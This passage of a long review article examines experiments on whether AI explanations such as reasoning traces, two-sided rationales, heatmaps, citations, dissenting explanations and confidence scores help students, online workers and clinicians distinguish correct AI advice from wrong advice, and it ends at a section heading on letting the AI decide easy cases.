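The paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, is consistent with this. It was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for post-hoc rationales and 41.9% for traces. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write that traces and rationales significantly increased false trust, and they report no significance tests. They attribute the high figure in the group without explanations to people's limited knowledge of the subjects. But the other groups came from the same population, so limited knowledge doesn't explain why their false trust was lower.

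The traces seem to have helped most on problems that participants said they couldn't solve, where they judged 46.7% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with a trace. On problems they said they could solve at once, they judged 80.0% correctly without an explanation and 63.6% with a trace. There were probably few of these problems, since the researchers had chosen people who would find the exam too hard.

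One analysis does support the idea that traces persuade people. Participants accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time when they said a trace had helped them understand the AI, and 35.6% of the time when they said it hadn't. But they judged fewer answers correctly when they said it had helped (55.8% versus 66.7%). A trace that seems helpful may therefore make people less critical of the answer. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so their judgment may have influenced the rating, since someone who has just called an answer wrong is unlikely to say the trace helped.

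The experiment is too small to rule out a substantial persuasive effect or a real improvement in people's ability to reject wrong answers. Each group judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on the 2-point change is roughly 14 points in either direction, even if every judgment is treated as independent.

### Reasons for and against the answer

The last row of the table is for what Palod and colleagues call dual explanations. They asked DeepSeek V3 for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. They compare this to a conference reviewer who lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and leaves the decision to someone else.

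These two-sided explanations were the only kind that clearly moved both rates in the right direction, raising acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 6. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, full traces produced the same accuracy and the same 21-point gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers. People shown two-sided explanations accepted fewer answers of both kinds than people shown full traces. The 6-point drop is also well within the margin of error.

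An example in the paper shows why such explanations might help less than their format suggests. The AI had correctly solved an integral, and the case for its answer worked through the solution. The case against it listed possible mistakes, such as a sign error in the last step, but didn't indicate whether the AI had made any of them. A reader who can't do the calculation learns only that errors are possible. If the answer had been wrong and the text had identified the faulty step, the reader would have had something to check.

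The value of a two-sided explanation depends on whether the argument for the correct side is stronger. If a model argues equally well for both sides, the explanation doesn't help readers choose between them. Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's top two answers in their experiments and found no measurable benefit over explaining one. GPT-5's sentences about all four LSAT options are the most encouraging counterexample, but no experiment has yet compared them with GPT-5's reasons for its chosen option alone.

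### Sources, contradictions and links to evidence

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw clickable sources relied more on Theta's right answers and less on its wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on right answers by more than sources did, but they didn't reduce reliance on wrong answers.

It isn't clear that people checked anything, though. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that participants in a question-answering experiment, apparently this one, clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect that participants were partly swayed by the names of reputable websites. Relying on those names would help when an AI picks its sources well, but would be dangerous when it invents them or cites pages that don't support its answer.

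People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. This makes sense because a reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. But Kim and colleagues used contradictions that had occurred naturally in the chatbots' responses, and only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had any. Those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Readers would also see fewer of these warning signs from a model that contradicts itself less often, even if it were still wrong.

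Warren and colleagues asked 208 people recruited online to assess an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict with one click on the same screen, but couldn't see the names of the sources. Some also saw a rationale for the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete.

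The task's design nudged people towards using the AI. In an early version, participants decided whether each claim was true, and Warren and colleagues saw them read the documents and ignore the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and set a five-minute limit. The early version suggests that people with time and good evidence may have little use for a rationale.

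*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested links from individual claims to the calculations behind them. In the study, 90 people rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong, including one that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the correct figure was 1,844.

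| Average rating | No explanation | Program code and its output | Links to the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The links produced by far the best separation, but the researchers had marked the wrong statements and the conflicting figures in red, so participants only had to notice the colour. A real system could mark an error only if its own checker caught it, and nobody tested what people would do if the checker missed an error or marked a correct claim as wrong.

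The group shown program code provides better evidence that people can check an AI's claims, because nothing in the code was marked. Ratings of wrong statements still fell significantly, even though 16 of the 30 people in the group had little or no programming experience. They could compare the printed results with the claim. Law and colleagues measured only how accurate the statements seemed, so it is unclear whether people would have made better decisions.

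Evidence also has to be worth the effort of reading it. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited text that a language model had written about scientific papers. One interface gave ordinary source citations. The other broke the text into separate claims, matched them with evidence from the papers, and flagged those without support. Participants trusted the model less with the second interface, but they didn't change its text measurably more. They were short of time, many found the extra information cluttered, and correcting the text was tedious.

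A trivia tournament shows which features of a rationale people respond to. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of experienced players who first answered each question on their own, then saw answers, confidence scores and rationales from two AI teammates. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A perfect judge who always picked the better of the two AIs' answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

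Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the rationales. The best signs of a correct answer were a good grasp of the question and coherent reasoning, as rated by a language model. Players tended to choose rationales that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Pointing to specific evidence in the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both correct answers and players' choices. Such rationales were also associated with players giving up wrong answers 12% more often.

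These are correlations, and every team saw rationales, so the tournament can't show how much the rationales contributed. Players cited the rationale as their reason for only 4.4% of their decisions to change an answer, and agreement among the AIs for 54.8%. That agreement was a much better sign of accuracy than agreement among the verdicts in the car experiment, because different people had built these AIs.

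### What changes when the AI is rarely wrong?

Researchers usually choose questions so that the AI makes many mistakes. It was right on 50% of the exam problems, 60% of the LSAT questions and 75% of the cars. Palod and colleagues explain that if an AI were nearly perfect, people who trusted every answer would do well with any explanation. A nearly perfect AI would also make far too few mistakes to measure how often people catch them. If it were wrong 2% of the time, 25 people judging eight answers each would see about four wrong answers in total.

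The accuracy of the AI advice in these experiments can therefore be far from what people get in practice. The strongest models Ku tested got 97% to 99% of LSAT questions right. Suppose the advice in Cohen and colleagues' experiment had been 98% accurate and the students had treated right and wrong advice exactly as before. Out of 1,000 questions, they would have got 618 right with the AI's answer alone and 884 with GPT-5's rationales. Nearly all of that gain would come from accepting correct advice. Even with the rationales, the students would do much worse than the AI, because they would reject 106 correct answers and catch only nine or ten errors.

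People who find that the AI is almost always right will probably accept more of its answers and may stop reading the rationales. That would bring their accuracy closer to the AI's, but they might then miss the few errors that remain. None of these experiments tested whether this happens, and the question matters more as models improve.

Which explanation looks best also depends on how often the AI is wrong. On the exam problems, people were equally accurate with full traces and two-sided explanations only because half the answers were wrong. With two-sided explanations, people were 8.3 percentage points less likely to accept an answer than with traces, whether the answer was right or wrong. Suppose the AI were right 95% of the time and these rates held. For every 1,000 answers, switching from traces to two-sided explanations would lead people to reject about 79 more right answers and accept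 about 4 fewer wrong ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

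## Do explanations help doctors and other professionals?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers who knew little about the task. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans may recognize when an AI's reasons are wrong. Professionals may also know things about a case that the AI doesn't, and they are responsible for the outcome. Explanations could therefore be more useful to them than to an online worker judging hotel reviews.

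The medical evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. This count weights every study equally, regardless of its size or quality.

Some medical experiments also test only correct advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, the AI was right in every case, so explanations that simply made participants more likely to follow it would have looked like an improvement.

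### Heatmaps that pointed outside the lungs

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI clear enough for clinicians to review. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues tested whether such a review catches errors (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

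Participants judged two cases alone and six with an AI's ratings of how likely each disease was. About half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the AI relied on. In three of the six cases, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

Clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's advice added or took away.

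| AI model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased advice by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate with biased advice than with no AI.

This result is disappointing because the heatmaps often showed the error. e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, another version of the same article, includes the X-ray of a patient who didn't have pneumonia. The model had picked up signs of age, such as low bone density, and the heatmap clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Fok and Weld had used a very similar case to illustrate an error that highlights can reveal.

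Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means. A bright patch over a bone shows which part of the image influenced the model, but not that the model was using the bone to estimate the patient's age. The clinicians also had the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results, but these didn't prevent them from being misled either.

### Small average gains and large individual differences

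*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which heatmaps also added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in a fixed order. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant.

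Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of explanation. Nine sonographers and one trainee doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images at each of three stages. The AI explained its estimates by comparing parts of each image with images from its training data, as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week one they have seen before.

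The ten participants' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 days when they saw the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation. The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so most of them would have done better by copying it. The improvement from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6), although a study this small could also have missed a useful benefit.

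Participants' reactions to the explanations varied widely around the average. One participant agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

Participants who said the explanations had helped tended to be those who had improved (r = 0.74). Nicolson and colleagues contrast this unusual result with *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment on intensive-care doctors that found no correlation between how useful doctors rated explanations and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. A correlation based on ten people is too little evidence to overturn the earlier findings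 that ratings are a poor guide to an explanation's effect.

The explanations didn't increase trust either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Yet 79% of the acute-care staff surveyed in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases trust.

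### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

Written rationales have produced a more encouraging result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. One group worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

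- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a single diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale

Radiologists who saw step-by-step rationales were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040). The 7.2-point benefit is much larger than would be expected from the pooled experiments, but its confidence interval is wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

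Some of that benefit probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 80%. That could account for up to five of the 7.2 points, even if doctors treated its advice as before.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, accuracy was still higher with the step-by-step format (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step rationales and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The second comparison is fairer but leaves fewer cases, so it could miss a real benefit.

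The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, it counts only GPT-4's first choice.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

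Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps doctors spot its errors. Their figures support this when a step-by-step rationale is compared with a list of five diagnoses. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the rationale as with a plain diagnosis.

The biggest advantage over the plain diagnosis came when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong. Radiologists followed 94.0% of these diagnoses, although mistakes in the steps should have made them more doubtful if they were checking carefully. This comparison is only suggestive because the formats didn't have errors in the same cases, but it fits persuasion at least as well as careful checking.

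The poor result for the list is also a reason to be cautious about explanations that cover several options, even though such explanations seemed to help students with GPT-5's advice on law school questions. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

### Are experts harder to mislead than novices?

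*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in August 2026, is the largest comparison of experts and novices. In the first of its two experiments, 623 members of the public judged from photographs whether each of 12 skin marks was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw a heatmap, similar images or a rationale from a language model.

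| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With a rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as would happen if they worked by persuading people to follow the advice. Compared with showing only the prediction and confidence, adding rationales raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 6.5 points when the advice was wrong. If those figures held for other AIs, rationales would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

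In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the much harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. They could enter up to three diagnoses. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with rationales. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that rationales made doctors less accurate, but there is no sign that they helped accuracy. Doctors who read rationales were better at judging when their own answers were right.

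Wrong advice didn't reduce the doctors' accuracy, even when it came with a rationale. Xu and colleagues describe the doctors as resilient, but they were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. If that rate also applied to the cases where the AI was wrong, bad advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, far less than the 21.1 points the public lost on the easier task.

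Rejecting good advice was a bigger problem for these doctors. The researchers chose cases so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, but after seeing its answer, the doctors put the correct disease first only about a third of the time. They included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested expertise more fairly by also giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. But doctors also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, particularly if it came with a rationale.

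Other medical experiments partly fit this account. Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped doctors who weren't specialists in reading X-rays but brought specialists no significant benefit. The advice in that study was correct, so being easier to persuade was an advantage. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. Professional training therefore offers only partial protection against bad explanations.

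### Citations that seem to support the answer

A doctor who can't judge an answer from memory may be able to check it against a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from an AI called CORA, with citations from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

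The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw CORA's answer without citations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the sources. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, higher than the doctors' final accuracy.

The ratings show when doctors changed their minds. The table covers the cases in which either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both.

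| Doctor's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues call the 35% a safety risk because doctors gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The danger is real, but relying on supported answers was still sensible, because following CORA in every supported case would have given 121 correct answers out of 144, compared with the doctors' final 101.

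The doctors' caution about unsupported answers reduced their overall accuracy. They kept 23 of 25 correct answers (92%) but turned down 33 of 50 corrections. They finished with 40 correct answers out of 75, whereas following CORA every time would have given them 50.

These figures don't prove that the citations caused the changes. The researchers didn't vary the citations at random, and a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to say that a source supported it. The researchers told doctors to judge support separately from correctness, but that is hard to do.

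### Reasons for changing a nurse's shift

Far fewer experiments have involved professionals outside medicine's diagnostic specialties. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested a planning tool at a German hospital with 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses (*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 2026). The tool suggested changes to a monthly shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when it forecast too many staff. Each participant reviewed six suggestions without reasons and six with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

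Participants accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them. Their confidence hardly changed either, at 5.69 and 5.75 on a seven-point scale. They generally spoke well of the explanations in interviews, but their questionnaire ratings of the tool did not differ significantly with and without explanations. The experiment had 16 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect on acceptance.

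Explanations did change where participants looked, as measured by eye-tracking glasses. The typical share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan. That would be worrying if managers would notice bad suggestions by looking at the plan. But the explanations also added text to read, which would draw attention to that part of the screen even if people checked just as carefully. The researchers didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so the data can't show whether spending less time on the plan led to worse decisions.

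Explanations in a professional's own terms can increase acceptance of AI recommendations, though greater acceptance doesn't by itself mean better decisions. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), clinicians saw an AI's result alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. Senior doctors moved 34% of the way from their first answer towards the AI's with the result alone, 57% with SHAP scores, and 73% when the clinical interpretation was added.

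None of these controlled experiments reproduced the responsibility professionals have at work. Doctors judged written cases, photographs or stored scans, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. A doctor treating a real patient might check an explanation more carefully, or might follow the AI because doing so seems easier to defend.

Even less research has tested whether explanations help when professionals know something the software doesn't. A ward manager, for example, may know that a nurse can't work nights this month because a parent is ill. The nurses in the scheduling experiment had invented names, so the managers couldn't use that kind of knowledge. An explanation based on staffing levels might help managers see what the software left out, but testing this would require real plans for people they know.

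## Which designs help people tell right advice from wrong?

In most of the experiments so far, explanations either changed how readily people followed the AI or made no clear difference. Researchers have tried to improve on this by making people think before they see the advice, explaining something other than the AI's answer, and teaching people when the AI fails. Such a design helps people tell right advice from wrong if they correct more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its right answers.

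Many designs help people reach the right answer when the AI is wrong, but also make them less likely to accept correct advice. Whether these designs are worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, each percentage point lost in acceptance of correct advice has to come with at least three points gained in recovery from wrong advice, or overall accuracy falls.

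### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

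Some participants saw the recommendation and its explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle column follows from the other two and is not in the paper.

| Condition | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
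| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled recovery and cut how often people copied the AI's wrong choice from 64% of cases to 48%. But their accuracy seems to have dropped about five points when the AI was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

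Some of the extra recovery may have come from people who never clicked the button to see the advice and so couldn't be misled by it. The three versions didn't differ measurably, so it is unclear whether thinking, waiting or not seeing the advice helped.

People rated the systems with cognitive forcing as somewhat more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked them slightly less, but this difference was significant only among people who enjoy thinking. That group also had the clearest drop in overreliance, from 77% to 57%.

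### Explaining why the person's likely answer is worse

An ordinary explanation justifies the AI's answer, but a person with a different answer in mind may want to know what is wrong with their own. A contrastive explanation compares the two answers. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive explanations with 628 people, who had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters.

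One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended Pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility. The researchers predicted what people would choose with a model trained on earlier participants' unaided answers, then used GPT-4 to describe the differences between the two exercises.

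People answered five questions without help before the main task and five more afterwards. On the later questions, those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations (p = 0.02) and 32% after no AI help. So they had learned something about exercise, but the eight-point advantage over ordinary explanations is less than half a question per person, and the researchers tested only what people remembered immediately after the task.

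Contrastive explanations did not help people judge the advice itself. While the AI was helping, accuracy was 56% with contrastive explanations and 58% with ordinary ones. Both groups followed 58% of the wrong advice.

The way the researchers created the AI's errors may explain this. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was also wrong, and usually worse, so a reader who compared the two carefully would still have ended up with a wrong answer. In a fairer test, the person's likely answer would sometimes be correct.

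Another group answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed 59% of the wrong advice, so answering first did not protect them as it seemed to in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation aimed at someone's answer is unusually persuasive. People in this group also found the design less pleasant and felt less competent than those who saw the comparison before answering.

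### Adding an argument against the AI

A more direct way to counter persuasion is to show people the case for the opposite answer. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, did this with the fake hotel reviews. They trained a second classifier and picked 20 reviews on which it disagreed with the classifier that gave the advice. The advice was wrong on eight of them.

The study split its 178 participants into four groups. The first saw only the advice, and the second also saw highlighted words that supported it. The third saw the advice and those highlights, followed by the second classifier's opposite answer with its own highlights. The fourth saw words for and against the advice, all from the first classifier.

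People who saw a dissenting explanation from a second classifier followed wrong advice significantly less often than people who saw one explanation (p < 0.001). They also followed it less often than people who saw both kinds of words from one classifier (p = 0.009), so the extra information alone doesn't explain the effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the dissenting explanation trusted the AI least.

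Reingold and colleagues argue that if people had simply become more reluctant to follow any advice, accuracy would have dropped. But when an AI is right 60% of the time, following both its right and wrong advice ten percentage points less often lowers accuracy by only two points. A comparison of groups of about 45 people could easily fail to detect that. On the full set of reviews, where the classifier is right much more often, the same reluctance would lower accuracy far more.

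A later comparison group makes it look likely that dissenting explanations made people reluctant to follow the advice in general. The 45 people in this group judged the same reviews without any AI and got 61% right. They agreed with the first classifier, whose answers they never saw, about as often as people who saw dissenting explanations did. The dissenting explanations seem to have cancelled the influence of the advice without helping people tell which advice was good.

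No group saw the second classifier's answer without its highlights, so the experiment also can't show whether the highlights mattered. Learning that two classifiers disagree may be enough to make people cautious.

### Giving evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that AI tools leave out the recommendation. He compares two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always announces the right answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. Miller calls AI that works like Prudence evaluative AI. He argues that it suits experts, who form a few likely hypotheses and then look for evidence on each. He recommends it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider.

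Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI measured how strongly each fact about a house supported a price band:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact | this band) / P(fact | other bands)]

A construction quality counts in favour of a high price if it is, for example, three times as common among high-priced houses as among the others, and it has zero weight if it is equally common in both groups. The researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

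| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence on the AI's answer, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three price bands, no recommendation | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Showing evidence on every band reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. The benefit was about three times the harm, a trade-off similar to that of cognitive forcing in the meal experiment. Showing the evidence took no measurable extra time (18.1 minutes against 17.9). People also assigned more accurate probabilities to the three bands.

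However, this result depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the change would produce more correct answers only while the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. Even the 76% figure is optimistic, because someone who disagrees with a wrong answer may pick the other wrong band.

The evidence itself can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. In a follow-up in which people explained their decisions, everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high. The AI chooses the price band with the most evidence in its favour, so a person who adds up the evidence will usually arrive at the AI's answer, even though the designers left it out.

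Other designs start from the person's own reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people built an investment portfolio with help from two AIs. One recommended funds, and the other commented on the reasons people had written for their own choices. The comments led to slightly better portfolios but took more mental effort, and people were evenly split on which AI they preferred. Investing has no single right answer, so the study can't show whether people became better at rejecting bad advice.

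Reicherts and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which pilots accepted continuous support, such as highlighted constraints at nearby airports, more readily than recommendations. Continuous support also led to less overreliance, and combining it with recommendations made the pilots' decisions faster.

### Teaching people when the AI fails

The designs above are meant to improve each decision as people make it. Another approach is to let people learn from the AI's record. The pooled results from Berger and colleagues suggested that explanations might work better with outcome feedback, but that comparison was mostly between different experiments. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) varied explanations and feedback directly in two experiments with 1,511 people, reported in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*.

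Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after meeting at a speed-dating event. They first judged 12 couples on their own, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's estimates. Some saw which facts influenced the AI's estimates in general, some saw which facts influenced its estimate for that couple, and some saw no explanation. After each couple, half of each group learned whether there had been a second date.

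The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and revises to 60% has moved half of the way toward the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. Explanations did not reliably increase this weight. Feedback increased it more than explanations did, but neither improved accuracy by much.

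Part of the reason is that feedback also produced more extreme reactions. Some people went past the AI's estimate, for example moving from 40% to 90% when the estimate was 80%. Others moved away from it, often after they had followed the AI on one couple and found that their own first estimate had been closer.

If a perfectly calibrated AI gives couples a 70% chance of wanting a second date, about three in ten of those couples still won't want one. A person who sees only a few cases can easily treat each of these as a failure, and will then learn to distrust good advice. Feedback may work better over hundreds of cases, or on tasks where outcomes depend less on luck.

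People who are told where the AI fails don't have to work it out from a few outcomes. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found that this helped people operating a changing system with an AI's support. This approach is promising because people who know the AI's weaknesses can tell which advice to doubt. For example, a moderator who knows that the classifier misjudges reviews of New York hotels can keep trusting it on reviews of Chicago hotels.

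*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced how much people picked up an AI's biases. But a warning that doesn't indicate which advice is likely to be wrong may also make people reject good advice.

### Is a confidence score enough?

A calibrated confidence score is a simpler way to show which advice to doubt. If a score is calibrated, about 80% of the answers the AI gives with 80% confidence are right. In the beer-review experiment, most of the AI's errors had low confidence scores, and even explanations that adapted to those scores added no measurable benefit.

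*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared confidence scores with more demanding designs by giving 108 people 20 decisions about meals for diabetes. Accuracy rose significantly when people saw confidence scores (p = 0.004), but not when the AI asked them questions to make them reflect (p = 0.302) or when they entered their own confidence (p = 0.674). The study gives no reason to prefer the more demanding designs, but it doesn't prove that confidence scores work better, because each group had only 18 people.

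Even a good confidence score helps only if people use it well. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied this in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false with the help of calibrated probabilities from GPT-4o.

When the AI was confident, people who saw its probability estimate were less accurate than the AI alone. They gave its assessment too little weight, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgment. Cognitive forcing and dissenting explanations would not obviously help here, since both encourage people to resist the AI.

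### Letting the AI decide the easy cases

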